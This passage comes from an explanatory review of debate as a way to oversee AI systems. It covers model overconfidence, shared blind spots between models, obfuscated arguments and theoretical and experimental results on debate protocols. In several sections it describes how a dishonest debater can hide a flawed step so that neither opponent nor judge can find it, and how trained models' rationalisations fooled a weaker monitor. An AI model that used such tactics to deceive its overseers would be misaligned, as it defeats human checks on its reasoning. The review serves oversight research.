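Models may still engage in motivated reasoning despite this result. Pate and colleagues tested whether the models' responses followed the human pattern, and a model could have biases of its own without following it. A sentence about party loyalty may also have little effect on a model that has no party. Pate and colleagues contrast their results with earlier work in which models given political personas did show humanlike motivated reasoning. In Howe and Carroll's experiment the motive came from the reward, as it does when debaters are trained to win. On this evidence, rewards are a much stronger way to produce motivated reasoning in a model than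 instructions borrowed from psychology experiments.

### Two debaters who both expect to win

In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) studied something closer to the bias blind spot. They ran 60 debates on six policy motions among ten models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini. Each debate had an opening, a rebuttal and a final speech. After each speech, the debater privately rated its chance of winning from 0 to 100 and explained the rating.

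In the rebuttals, each debater had to quote the opponent's claims and answer them. Both sides still tended to grow more confident during the debate, although a debater that noticed its case was in trouble should have become less confident while its opponent became more so. Average confidence was 72.9% after the opening, 77.7% after the rebuttal and 83.3% after the final speech. At the end of 61.7% of the debates, both sides put their chances of winning above 75%.

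Prasad and Nguyen call this logically impossible, which is slightly too strong. Each debater gave its rating after writing a speech but before seeing the opponent's speech for that round, so both could reasonably have given high ratings in a particular debate. But exactly one side wins each debate, so accurate ratings would average 50%. The actual average was 83.3%, which implies about 100 wins for the 120 debaters, when the 60 debates could produce only 60.

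Debaters may have been confident partly because they thought they were better than their opponents. To rule this out, Prasad and Nguyen had each model debate a copy of itself and told it that the opponent was equally capable. Confidence still rose from 64.1% to 75.2%. When they also told the models that the chance of winning was exactly 50%, average confidence started at 50% and rose to 57.1%. Telling models to think about how the opponent could win worked better than most of the other changes, with confidence rising only from 67.0% to 70.1%.

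College debaters are overconfident too. Prasad and Nguyen cite a study in which the debaters put their chances of winning at 65% on average, though individual estimates varied far more than the models' did.

These ratings measure confidence in winning, and a debater could expect to win with a case it would reject if asked directly. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the models believed their own arguments. It also can't show whether more confident debaters won more often, because the AI judges contradicted one another and sometimes themselves. But it does suggest that a debater's confidence is a poor guide to whether its argument has held up. Losing debaters would rarely concede under a debate protocol that relied on them to do so.

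### No clear trend with capability

None of these four studies shows that motivated reasoning or overconfidence grows or shrinks with capability. Howe and Carroll trained a model of only one size. Gemma-3-4B, the smallest of Mirtaheri and Belkin's three models, followed hints most often, but the models came from different developers, so size may not be the reason. Pate and colleagues compared a "reasoning" model with an ordinary one from each developer, and neither type was consistently closer to human behaviour.

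Prasad and Nguyen looked for a link between overconfidence and model size, type or benchmark scores, and found no evidence of one. They tested only ten models, from several developers, so they could easily have missed a modest effect. They also cite research on tasks other than debate, which found that larger models were more overconfident on difficult tasks, while small ones were overconfident on everything. Most of the models in these studies were small, so the results may not apply to the largest current systems.

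The studies suggest that the reader's capability matters. The same rationalisations that fooled an 8-billion-parameter monitor almost never fooled a stronger one. This is good news for debate if the opponent is strong, but less so if the judge is weak.

### How to measure a shared blind spot

Even a strong debater that is rewarded for attacking can fail to expose a flaw in its opponent's argument if both tend to miss the same things. Their accuracy scores don't show whether they do, because two models that each answer half the questions correctly might fail on the same half or on opposite halves.

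Counting how often they agree isn't enough either, because accurate models agree a lot just by being right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, built a measure that corrects for this. It has the form

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement),

where the expected agreement is what two models with those accuracies would reach if their mistakes were unrelated. A score of 0 means that they agree no more than that, and a score of 1 means that they always agree. Negative scores are possible when models disagree more than chance would predict.

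Suppose two models each get 90% of a set of two-choice questions right. If their mistakes are unrelated, both are right on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% and both are wrong on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so they agree on 82%. If they actually agree on 91%, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.09 ÷ 0.18 = 0.5.

Here, a value of 0.5 means that more than half of each model's mistakes are also the other's. Each model is wrong on 10% of the questions, so their error rates add up to 20%. They disagree on 9% of the questions, and exactly one of them is wrong on each of those. The other 11 points come from questions that both get wrong, which the sum counts twice, so both are wrong on 5.5% of the questions. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would be wrong on 1%.

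When a question has more than two options, two models can both be wrong but give different answers. An older measure counted this as agreement, so it would have rated two models that were always wrong as identical even if they never gave the same answer. Goel and colleagues count only matching answers as agreement. They also use the probability that each model assigns to every option, so two models split 51 to 49 in opposite directions count as nearly alike even though their top answers differ.

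### Stronger models, more similar mistakes

Goel and colleagues applied the measure to 130 models on two sets of difficult multiple-choice questions. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with similarly accurate models from other developers, so that two versions of the same product wouldn't inflate the result. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, and the trend was stronger among models tuned to follow instructions. Question difficulty explained little of the trend, because similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions.

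*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reached the same conclusion with a simpler measure and more models. It measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and three wrong options per question, random choice among the wrong options would produce a match a third of the time, but the average was 60%. On another, with 349 models and usually nine wrong options, the average was 42%, against about 13% expected by chance.

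Models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture gave matching wrong answers more often. But accuracy was still associated with similar errors after Kim and colleagues controlled for these factors, and errors were most similar when both models were accurate. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two.

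Some of this agreement may come from the questions rather than the models. Certain wrong options are more tempting than others, so comparing models with random choice can overstate how similar they are. The answer key may also contain mistakes, in which case strong models that answer correctly will appear to make the same error. As models improve, any questions with wrong keys will make up a growing share of their recorded errors. I expect this to explain part of the trend, but probably not the large differences in similarity between related and unrelated models.

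Both teams measured similarity between models that existed at the time, not how similarity changes as one model is developed, and neither tested debate. Goel and colleagues leave debate to future work because their measure needs questions with fixed options.

### Does a different design help?

A developer worried about shared blind spots could pair models that work in different ways. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tests that idea, though in grading rather than debate.

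The researchers compared ordinary language models with "decision models", which return a probability for each permitted verdict and write no text. Both types graded material such as essays, chatbot replies and dialogue against written criteria, and the researchers compared their grades with those of human raters. One decision model was Jev, from the company TypeSafe. The language models were GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which reason before they answer. Systems this different might be expected to make different mistakes.

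Rao and Callison-Burch used seven sets of material, graded mostly on ordered scales. From each set they took the 12 wrong verdicts that Jev had been most confident about, 84 in all. The three language models gave 252 verdicts on these cases, and 242 (96.0%) repeated Jev's wrong answer. If the errors had been independent, about 50% would have done so. This baseline is high because it allows for habits that the systems share, such as grading more harshly than people. More expensive models from the same three developers repeated Jev's wrong answer in 94.8% of their verdicts.

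A second decision model, Perplexity's Decider, gave a less extreme result. The language models repeated 86.5% of its most confident errors, compared with an expected 47.9%, but on a set of learner essays they repeated no more of its errors than expected. Perplexity had trained Decider partly on examples labelled by a model closely related to Luna, so some resemblance is unsurprising.

"Wrong" here means different from the human raters' combined grade. In 62 of the 72 Jev errors where several people had graded the item, the raters disagreed with each other, so some of the machines' answers may have been defensible. Rao and Callison-Burch acknowledge this, and note that it can't explain the repeated errors on items where the raters were unanimous.

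The researchers also tried to exploit the remaining differences by letting a decision model settle the cases it was confident about and passing the rest to a language model. With language models from the cheaper tier, the best such combination beat the best single judge by only 2.7 percentage points, even when the researchers chose the confidence cut-off using the correct answers. A second system adds accuracy only where it is right and the first is wrong, and there were few such cases with Jev.

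### What a shared blind spot costs

In a debate, the judge never hears about a flaw that both debaters miss. Suppose each debater misses 20% of flaws. If their misses are independent, both miss 4% of flaws on average (0.2 × 0.2). If they always miss the same flaws, both miss 20%, and the second debater finds no flaws that the first doesn't.

If two models have the same miss rate *m* and a similarity score of *k*, they both miss a given flaw with probability *m*² + *k* × *m*(1 − *m*). This probability rises from *m*² when *k* is 0 to *m* when *k* is 1.

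| Similarity of the two debaters | Each misses 20% of flaws | Each misses 10% of flaws |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 4% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 5.5% |
| 1 (same flaws) | 20% | 10% |

More capable debaters each miss fewer flaws, but the trend Goel and colleagues found suggests that their errors also become more similar, which makes them more likely to miss the same flaws. In the table, two weaker debaters with independent errors let 4% of flaws through, while two stronger ones with a similarity of 0.5 let 5.5% through. A developer could therefore halve the share of flaws each debater misses and still end up with a slightly worse check. These figures are only illustrative, because the two studies of similarity measured wrong answers to exam questions, not overlooked flaws in arguments.

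Two copies of one model won't necessarily miss exactly the same flaws, though self-play looks like the worst case for shared blind spots. Each copy generates its text with some randomness, and one looks for reasons to accept an argument while the other looks for reasons to reject it.

Model judges can share the blind spot too. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge whether other models' free-text answers were correct, without the answer key. All nine were more generous to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers corrected for the judged models' accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B judged a smaller Qwen model right 71% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B right 67% of the time. On the multiple-choice version, where the researchers could check the answers, the smaller Qwen model scored 41% and Llama scored 51%.

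### Reading somebody else's argument

The problem may be smaller than these figures suggest. A model can miss a flaw because it doesn't look for it or because it wouldn't recognise it. The people in the experiment by Trouche and colleagues often missed flaws because they didn't look for them. If models are similar, a copy told to attack could find much of what the original overlooked.

Howe and Carroll's monitor offers some indirect support. It was an untrained copy of the model whose answers it checked, and it caught violations that the trained copy had justified, so the same underlying model could recognize the problem without the trained habit. But when the monitor also read the trained copy's argument, it approved some of the answers it had rejected. An opponent in a debate has to read the argument too, although a reward for refuting it might make the opponent harder to persuade.

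The evidence from judging is less favourable. Goel and colleagues' judges had no stake in defending the work they read, which came from other models, but they still favoured models that made mistakes similar to their own. Where a model lacks the relevant knowledge or has learned something false, telling it that the text came from an opponent won't help. An opponent with different training might help, and Goel and colleagues suggest that models may be better at checking each other's solutions when they are less alike. But coming from different companies is weak evidence that two models are less alike, because Kim and colleagues found that accurate models from different companies agree closely on wrong answers.

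None of these experiments compares the two situations directly. To do so, a researcher could show a model the same flawed argument twice, once as its own work and once as an opponent's, and count how many of the flaws it finds each time. The test would also have to include sound arguments, to count spurious critiques.

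## Why might a truthful debater beat a more capable liar?

Telling the truth may be an advantage in a debate, because a lie has to fit with everything else the liar says. Irving and colleagues conjectured on this basis that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If lying is hard enough, a truthful debater could beat a more capable liar. Researchers have since proved versions of the conjecture, each with its own assumptions about what the two sides can do.

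### A false total needs a false part

Irving and colleagues illustrate the idea with a debate about how many primes are in a huge range. A judge can quickly test whether one number is prime, but can't test them all. So when Alice states a total, she must also split the range in half and give a count for each half. Bob says which half is wrong, Alice splits that half, and they continue until only one number is left, which the judge can test.

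Here is a small version. There are 25 primes up to 100, but Alice claims there are 26.

| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count |
|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 26 | 25 |
| 51–100 | 11 | 10 |
| 76–100 | 5 | 4 |
| 88–100 | 3 | 2 |
| 88–94 | 2 | 1 |
| 88–91 | 2 | 1 |
| 90–91 | 1 | 0 |
| 91 | 1 | 0 |

At each split, Alice's two new counts must add up to her previous count, so if that count was false, at least one of the new ones must be false too. She can choose which half contains the error, but she can't remove it. After seven splits she is claiming that 91 is prime, and the judge can see that 91 is 7 × 13. If she had told the truth throughout, all of Bob's challenges would have ended at a true claim.

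The judge only has to add pairs of numbers and test one number at the end. Doubling the range adds one split, so 40 splits are enough for about a trillion numbers. The same method works for a long simulation. Alice states the final result and the result at the halfway point, and Bob says which half contains the mistake.

Bob has the hard job because he has to know which half is wrong each time. With 100 numbers, he can count the primes himself, but with a trillion, he needs a lot of computing power or a clever shortcut.

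### What the PSPACE result assumes

To find out how far this method could go, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a program that runs in polynomial time. Its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, the usual theoretical standard for a feasible computation.

If a model gives such a judge an answer to check, the two can handle the class of questions called NP, whose solutions may be hard to find but are easy to check, like a large sudoku. Adding an opponent extends the range. Alice proposes a plan, Bob looks for an objection that defeats it, and the judge decides whether the objection works. This lets them settle whether there is a plan that survives every possible objection. Each extra turn lets them handle questions with one more layer of reply.

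If the number of turns can grow with the length of the question, debate can settle every question in PSPACE, the class of questions a computer could answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it took. Examples include counting primes exactly and playing perfectly in a version of Go with a limited number of moves. Most computer scientists believe PSPACE is much larger than NP, though nobody has proved it.

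The result holds only if both debaters play optimally, so Irving and colleagues assume that both have unlimited computing power. However cunningly Alice lies, Bob always knows which half is false. The theorem therefore allows the debaters to be far more capable than the judge, but assumes they are as capable as each other. Irving and colleagues describe the theorem as an analogy and don't expect real systems to solve every problem in PSPACE.

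### Errors that nobody can find

Real debaters have limited computing power, and this gives a liar an opening. In 2020, Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, described experiments in which people debated physics problems before judges who were not experts. Dishonest debaters had been evading questions and exploiting ambiguous words. The researchers countered these tactics with a more structured format and with cross-examination, in which a debater questions a saved copy of its opponent that doesn't know how the debate has gone since. (When the debaters were people, a teammate stood in for the copy.)

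They had no fix for a third tactic: dishonest debaters could often build obfuscated arguments, whose errors neither side could locate.

Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A fast test shows it isn't prime, but finding its factors is infeasible. The liar says it is prime, picks some number X, and makes two claims: RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X, and it has none above X. The honest debater knows at least one claim is false. But if it could always tell which one, it could find the factors by repeating the exercise with different values of X.

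This trick probably wouldn't work because the honest debater could explain to the judge that testing a number is easy and factoring it is hard. The obfuscated physics arguments were more troubling because they looked much like honest ones.

A liar doesn't need to know where the error is to build such an argument. To defend a false claim F, it picks another claim, A, that seems about 50% likely to be true, and argues for both "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false. If A is true, the second statement is false, because F is false. If A is false, logicians count the second statement as true. Since the liar doesn't know whether A is true, it doesn't know which statement is false. It can then split both statements in the same way. After ten rounds there are 1,024 statements, and exactly one of them is false.

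Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps that look alike, and one is false. If the opponent checks 20 of them at random, it has a 2% chance of finding the false step. It would need to check 500 for an even chance. An honest argument of the same length would pass all 20 checks, and the flawed argument passes them 98% of the time, so the judge learns very little from the result. The flawed argument usually wins if the judge accepts any argument in which nobody can point to a flaw, but a judge who rejects long arguments because they might contain a hidden flaw will reject honest ones too.

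### Why extra ability may not help

A more capable truthful debater may be more certain that the conclusion is false without being any better at finding the false step. As Barnes and Christiano point out, experts often know things through concepts and intuitions built up from many examples. An experienced physicist may see at once that an answer is wrong without knowing which of 1,000 steps failed, and a layperson can't easily check the physicist's intuition. Ability does help when the argument follows the expert's own concepts closely enough for them to spot the error.

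Checking steps faster also helps the truthful debater, but the liar can cancel that advantage with a few more rounds. In a recursive debate, the debaters write out only the part they are arguing about, so one more round can double the number of steps where the error might be. If the truthful debater becomes able to check ten times as many steps, four more rounds can give the liar sixteen times as many places to hide the error.

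Self-play doesn't solve the problem. If the liar knew where the error was, a copy of the same model would probably know too. But an obfuscated argument works because the liar has deliberately built it so that neither copy knows where the error is.

It isn't clear how often language models would learn this tactic. The experiments used human debaters and physics questions, and according to a reply in the post's comments, the researchers hadn't systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws.

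Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate between limited debaters can be trusted with arguments short enough for the debaters to check in full, and with arguments robust enough that they can only be wrong if many of their steps are wrong. Later protocols have relied on one kind or the other.

### Writing out the whole argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) uses arguments that the debaters can check in full. "Doubly-efficient" means the truthful debater and the judge both have a manageable amount of work. In the simplest version with cross-examination, Alice writes out every step of her argument, Bob points to one step he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step.

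For an argument with *T* steps, the truthful debater's work grows only slightly faster than *T*, and the number of human judgements stays the same however long the argument is. The truthful debater can always win, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. In the 1,000-step example, Bob would check every step and point to the false one. Alice's greater ability wouldn't help her, because she has to express the argument in steps that Bob can check. If Bob were the liar, he would have to call a correct step false, and the judge would see that it was correct.

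People don't always agree about a step, so in another version Alice predicts what share of people will accept it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice leaves out one study because its methods are flawed, and predicts that 75% of human raters will agree. If Bob objects, the raters vote, and Alice wins if the result is close enough to 75%. Small errors in these predictions could add up over a long argument and change the conclusion. The judge needs more ratings when the conclusion is more sensitive to such errors.

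This protocol has two drawbacks. First, both debaters must predict human judgements very accurately, which the 2023 paper concedes may be beyond AI systems. Second, Alice must write out the whole argument in a form that people could check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that the written argument can be far too long to produce, even when the AI's own reasoning is short. The debaters would then have to return to exploring one branch at a time, which makes obfuscated arguments possible again.

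### Estimating instead of locating the error

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) try to keep the short recursive format without requiring the opponent to find the error. They first published the protocol in 2025 and corrected it in July 2026. Alice, the prover, makes the argument, and Bob, the estimator, gives probabilities.

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob gives his probability that the claim is true.
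2. Alice breaks the claim into a few subclaims.
3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims.
4. Alice picks one subclaim to pursue, and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
5. They repeat the process with that subclaim until it is simple enough for a human to judge.

In each round, the protocol compares Bob's earlier estimate for a claim with what his estimates for its subclaims imply. If Alice has correctly said whether the earlier estimate was too high or too low, she gains points, and she gains more when the difference is larger. If she gets the direction wrong, she loses points. In the last round, the protocol compares Bob's estimate with a human judgement instead. Rewards grow from round to round, so catching Bob late can make up for Alice's earlier losses.

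Suppose Alice gives ten subclaims, one of them is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob can say that exactly one is false and that each is 90% likely to be true, which is consistent with his view that the main claim is false. Alice would have to pick the false subclaim to earn much, but she will probably pick a true one, for which Bob's estimate is only 10 percentage points too low. If she does the same in the next round, he can estimate 99%, which is only 1 point too low. Bob therefore wins, whereas under the older rules he lost if nobody could find the error.

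This creates a problem for honest provers. Suppose Alice's argument is sound but needs all ten subclaims to be true. Bob can again give each subclaim a 90% chance of being true and say that exactly one is false, which would make the argument fail. Each of his estimates is only slightly wrong, but together they let him reject a true conclusion.

### The stability condition

To protect honest provers, Brown-Cohen and colleagues require the provers' arguments to be stable. Suppose each subclaim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong. The argument is ρ-stable if these errors change the conclusion with probability at most ρ × ε, however the errors are linked. A smaller ρ means a more robust argument.

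An argument that needs all ten of its subclaims to be correct has a ρ of 10. Suppose exactly one subclaim is wrong each time, and it is equally likely to be any of the ten. Each subclaim then has only a 10% chance of being wrong, but the conclusion always fails.

An argument from a majority can be much more stable. Suppose a claim stands if most published papers support it, and 66 of 99 do. At least 17 of those 66 would have to be wrong to overturn it. If the errors fall evenly across the 66 papers, each must be wrong about 26% of the time for the conclusion always to fail, so ρ is 66 ÷ 17, or about 3.9. If each paper has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that the conclusion is wrong is at most 3.9%.

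Brown-Cohen and colleagues think this condition is natural when people have to judge uncertain evidence. Mathematical proofs often don't meet it, because one false step can ruin a proof. They suggest using proof-checking software for mathematical subclaims and debate for the rest.

The first version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which led to an error in the main theorem. Three researchers found and fixed the mistake and are now co-authors.

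### How much computing power each side needs

Under the theorem, a truthful prover that can answer every subclaim and has a stable argument can expect a positive reward against any estimator, so it can beat one far more capable than itself.

A truthful estimator has no such protection. The theorem shows that for any strategy the prover uses, some estimator can limit the prover's rewards for wrong answers, but this estimator may need more computing power than the prover. The bound includes a factor of 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of subclaims in each round. That factor is 64 for two subclaims and more than a billion for ten, so the estimator's computing power can be comparable to the prover's only if each claim has very few subclaims. Deeper debates and greater precision further increase the computing power it needs.

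The estimator's guarantee also holds only on average over many questions, so a lying prover might still win on some. The estimator's strategy depends on the prover's, so the estimator would have to adapt whenever the prover changed during training. And the proof shows that a good estimator exists, but constructing it requires correct answers that would take exponential computing power to obtain, so training would have to find the estimator another way.

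### Checking the steps that matter

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Alice breaks her claim into subclaims and says whether each is true. Bob then calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in them. If it is more sensitive than the rules allow, Alice loses. Otherwise, Bob picks one subclaim at random, favoring those that matter more, and the debate continues on that one. A human judges the final subclaim.

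If Alice says that 66 of the 99 papers support her claim when a majority don't, she must be wrong about at least 17 of them. If Bob picks one of the 66 at random, he has at least a 17 in 66 chance, or just over a quarter, of finding one she is wrong about. If Alice had said that only 50 papers support her claim, a single error could remove her majority, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. Under this protocol, she would lose for relying on such a sensitive argument.

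The chance of catching a lie falls with each level of subclaims. With ρ = 4 and three levels, a single debate catches it with a probability of at least 1 in 4³, or 1 in 64. Repeating the debate about 190 times would catch the lie at least 95% of the time. That is many debates, but far fewer than the 970,299 final claims that three levels contain if each claim has 99 subclaims.

Bob only has to understand how the conclusion depends on the subclaims, not which of them are false, so a liar gains nothing by being much more capable than Bob. The guarantee also holds for each question rather than on average, and following the rules honestly is each side's best strategy, whatever the other does. Alice must still be able to solve the subproblems and find a robust argument for a true answer.

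But a more capable Bob gains nothing either. The protocol works mainly by random sampling, and for some robust arguments, sampling may not require an opponent. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) develops efficient protocols with a single prover. One type works when changing a small fraction of the human judgements behind an answer would not change the answer.

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol of this general kind can do much better. Their proof treats human judgement as a black box, so the debaters can ask for a judgement but can't use knowledge of how people reach it. If an argument has *d* levels, each with a sensitivity of at least ρ, Bob and the judge together need on the order of ρ*ᵈ* judgements to check it reliably. With three levels and ρ = 4, they need at least 58 to be right 95% of the time. If a conclusion depends on all 99 subclaims at each level, they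 need close to a million.

Better rules alone therefore can't make debate efficient for arguments like these. Some results in complexity theory get around similar limits by using the inner workings of the computation being verified. Li and colleagues think it implausible that the same methods could work for human judgement, because the methods would need something like its source code. They leave open whether weaker assumptions about the judge could help.

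The protocol also assumes that the final human judgement is always right. If the judge made random mistakes in 1% of debates, an honest Alice would lose at least one of 190 debates about 85% of the time. A practical version would have to tolerate some losses and use more debates to tell the judge's occasional mistakes from Alice's lies. Systematic judge errors would be worse, because repetition doesn't remove them.

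### A test with small models

These theorems show what good strategies can achieve, but training may not produce those strategies. In *When Debate Fails*, a paper for an AAAI summer symposium, Guan and Hou (2026) tested this by training language models on prover-estimator debate.

The debaters were mainly two copies of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a very small model from Meta, though some runs used versions with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters. They debated answers to multiple-choice questions about long passages. Larger models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, judged the debates in place of a human.

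Guan and Hou trained the estimator after every round of debates, using the larger models' verdicts on the subclaims. The estimator therefore got more help than it does in the theoretical protocol, where human judgement normally enters only at the end. They updated the prover with reinforcement learning after every fifth round, rewarding it for finding poor estimates and for breaking claims down in ways that led to correct answers.

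Neither model clearly improved. The estimator's errors fluctuated throughout training, and its accuracy stayed at around 60%. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its behaviour hardly changed. The larger versions had similar problems. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter version, the prover's subclaims had little to do with the claim they were meant to support, and the estimator gave probabilities near 50% at every level, even though it had access to the passage.

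The theory assumes calibrated estimates, coherent subclaims, a prover that responds to its reward and reliable final verdicts. Guan and Hou compared these assumptions with the results and found problems with all four. Poor subclaims made the larger models' verdicts less reliable, which gave the other two models worse information to learn from.

They conclude that the failure is structural, not just a matter of scale, because the right incentives don't guarantee that models will learn the right strategy. That may be true, but this experiment is weak evidence for it. The main run lasted at most 100 rounds, so the prover had no more than 20 updates. It barely changed, so the run can't show where the incentives would eventually have led. Their claim that the agents learned to exploit the estimator's weaknesses is also hard to reconcile with how little the prover learned.

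Guan and Hou acknowledge that their models were small and that limited computing power restricted the experiment. Training the 8-billion-parameter version for 120 rounds took four days. The debates were also shallow. The researchers didn't measure obfuscation or include arguments designed to hide a flaw, so they didn't test the problem that prover-estimator debate was meant to solve. Their results do show that a model must be able to write relevant subclaims and give sensible probabilities before the protocol's incentives can have much effect. More capable models would probably do both better, but Guan and Hou didn't test whether training would then make them honest.

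### Which capability gaps the theorems allow

Whether a truthful debater can beat a more capable liar depends on the protocol and, in prover-estimator debate, on which role it has.

| Protocol and truthful role | Can the liar be more capable? | What the truthful side must be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| Original recursive debate, either role | No, both have unlimited power | Find the false part at every split |
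| Doubly-efficient debate, either role | Yes, without limit | Work through the full argument and predict human judgements |
| Prover-estimator debate, prover | Yes, without limit | Answer every subclaim and find a stable argument |
| Prover-estimator debate, estimator | Not in general, since it may need more computing power than the liar | Give estimates that the prover can't exploit |
| Sensitivity-based debate, Alice | Yes, without limit | Answer every subclaim and find a robust argument |
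| Sensitivity-based debate, Bob | Yes, without limit | Calculate sensitivity and choose subclaims at random |

"Without limit" refers to computing power, not persuasiveness. In all of these protocols, the debaters can be far more capable than the judge on the original question, because the judge only has to decide a small part of it. But the protocols assume that the judge can decide that part correctly, or at least that human ratings of it are a sound standard. A liar persuasive enough to convince the judge that 91 is prime could still win.

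## What happens in experiments when the debaters' abilities vary?

Proofs about debate specify how each side must argue, but researchers usually set looser rules in experiments. They prompt ordinary chat models to argue in free text, without training them to debate, and the judge reads the whole exchange. Most of these experiments vary the gap between the debaters and the judge. Two teams also matched debaters of different ability against each other, but to rank them rather than to test whether a weak truthful debater can beat a strong liar.

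### Debates about a text the judge can't see

The early experiments used human debaters. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues published *Single-turn debate does not help humans answer hard reading-comprehension questions*, followed by a study with two turns. Both used QuALITY, a dataset of questions about long texts. Neither format significantly improved the judges' accuracy, according to a 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues. In 2023, Michael and colleagues found that debate helped when strong human debaters argued about a story hidden from the judge, but not when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters.

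Language models succeeded at the same kind of task in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024). Two copies of a model read a science-fiction story, and each argued for one of two answers to a question about it. The judge saw only the debate. Debaters could quote the story, and a tool marked which quotations appeared in it. The table gives the judges' accuracy.

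| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

GPT-4-Turbo scored 92.5% when it could read the full story, so debate recovered much of the accuracy the judge lost by not reading it. GPT-4-Turbo was both debater and judge, so the debaters' only advantage over the judge was that they had read the text.

It is less clear that the debaters helped by exposing each other's bad arguments. Kenton and colleagues point out that extra rounds made no difference in this experiment, and that the judge did better with the quotations alone than with both the quotations and the arguments. The debaters may have helped mainly by finding the right passages. Khan and colleagues also read every debate in which a human judge chose the wrong answer. The most common cause was a weak case from the truthful debater, usually because it had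 quoted the wrong parts of the story.

### Rating a debater on each side

Khan and colleagues also tested whether debate works better or worse as debaters become more persuasive. They built 20 debaters from four language models. Some simply argued, while others picked the most persuasive of several drafts or revised a draft after criticism. The debaters then competed in a tournament judged by GPT-4-Turbo, and each pair swapped sides so that neither gained from having the easier answers.

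They scored the tournament with Elo ratings, which come from chess. If two debaters have ratings *E*₁ and *E*₂, the chance that the judge picks the first one's answer is

1 ÷ (1 + 10^((*E*₂ − *E*₁) ÷ 400)).

If the two debaters have equal ratings, each has a 50% chance of winning. If the first debater leads by 400 points, the exponent is −1, and the first debater's chance is 1 ÷ 1.1, or about 91%. Only the difference between the ratings matters, so the zero point is arbitrary. Kenton and colleagues used the same formula with 500 in place of 400, so a point represents a slightly smaller advantage in their study, where a 400-point lead gives about an 86% chance of winning.

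Every debater argues for the correct answer in some debates and an incorrect one in others, so a single rating doesn't separate its skill from the effect of having the correct answer. Both teams therefore also gave each debater two ratings, as if it were one player when arguing for the correct answer and another when arguing for an incorrect one. The difference between the two ratings shows how much having the correct answer helps that debater win.

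In Khan and colleagues' tournament, models were more persuasive when they argued for the correct answer, and this advantage was larger for debaters with higher overall ratings. When copies of the same debater then argued against each other on new questions, judges were more accurate if the debaters were more persuasive. This would be expected from the ratings, because when both sides are equally skilled, only the advantage of having the correct answer remains.

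When consultants argued without an opponent, greater persuasiveness instead lowered the judge's accuracy. Their ability to persuade the judge improved most when they were defending wrong answers.

### A strong liar against a weak truthful debater

Khan and colleagues' main result, that more persuasive debaters lead to more accurate judges, is about debates between equals. It may not hold when only one debater becomes more persuasive. Suppose a weaker debater has a rating of 100 when arguing for the correct answer and 0 when arguing for the incorrect one, while a stronger debater has 350 and 200. Between equals, the correct side leads by 100 points if both debaters are weak and by 150 if both are strong. But the stronger debater arguing for the incorrect answer has a higher rating than the weaker one arguing for the correct answer, 200 to 100.

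| Truthful debater | Untruthful debater | Truthful side's lead | Chance that the truth wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | Weaker | 100 | 64% |
| Stronger | Stronger | 150 | 70% |
| Stronger | Weaker | 350 | 88% |
| Weaker | Stronger | −100 | 36% |

The stronger debater gains more from arguing for the truth than the weaker one (150 points against 100), as in Khan and colleagues' results. Replacing both weak debaters with strong ones raises the judge's accuracy from 64% to 70%. But if only the liar becomes stronger, accuracy falls to 36%, which is worse than chance. If nobody knows which side the stronger debater is on, accuracy averages 62% over the two mixed cases, slightly worse than with two weak debaters.

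A weaker debater arguing for the correct answer is favored to win only if its rating on that side is higher than the stronger debater's rating when arguing for the incorrect answer. How much better the stronger debater does with the correct answer is irrelevant, because it is arguing for the incorrect one. A growing advantage for the correct side is therefore a good sign for self-play, but weak evidence about debates between a new model and an old one.

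The tournaments included matches between unequal debaters, and a formula can use the ratings to predict the results of others. These predictions are least reliable for very uneven matches, which matter most here. Khan and colleagues used a Swiss-style tournament, which mostly pairs players with similar records, so predictions for such matches depend heavily on the formula being right. The formula also assumes that one number per side is enough to predict the result. A weak debater might do well against most opponents and still be unable to find the flaws in a much stronger debater's case, and its rating wouldn't show this.

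The measured advantage of arguing for the truth may also be too large. Both teams used models that their developers had tuned partly for honesty, which may make them bad at defending falsehoods. Training a model to win debates could remove this weakness.

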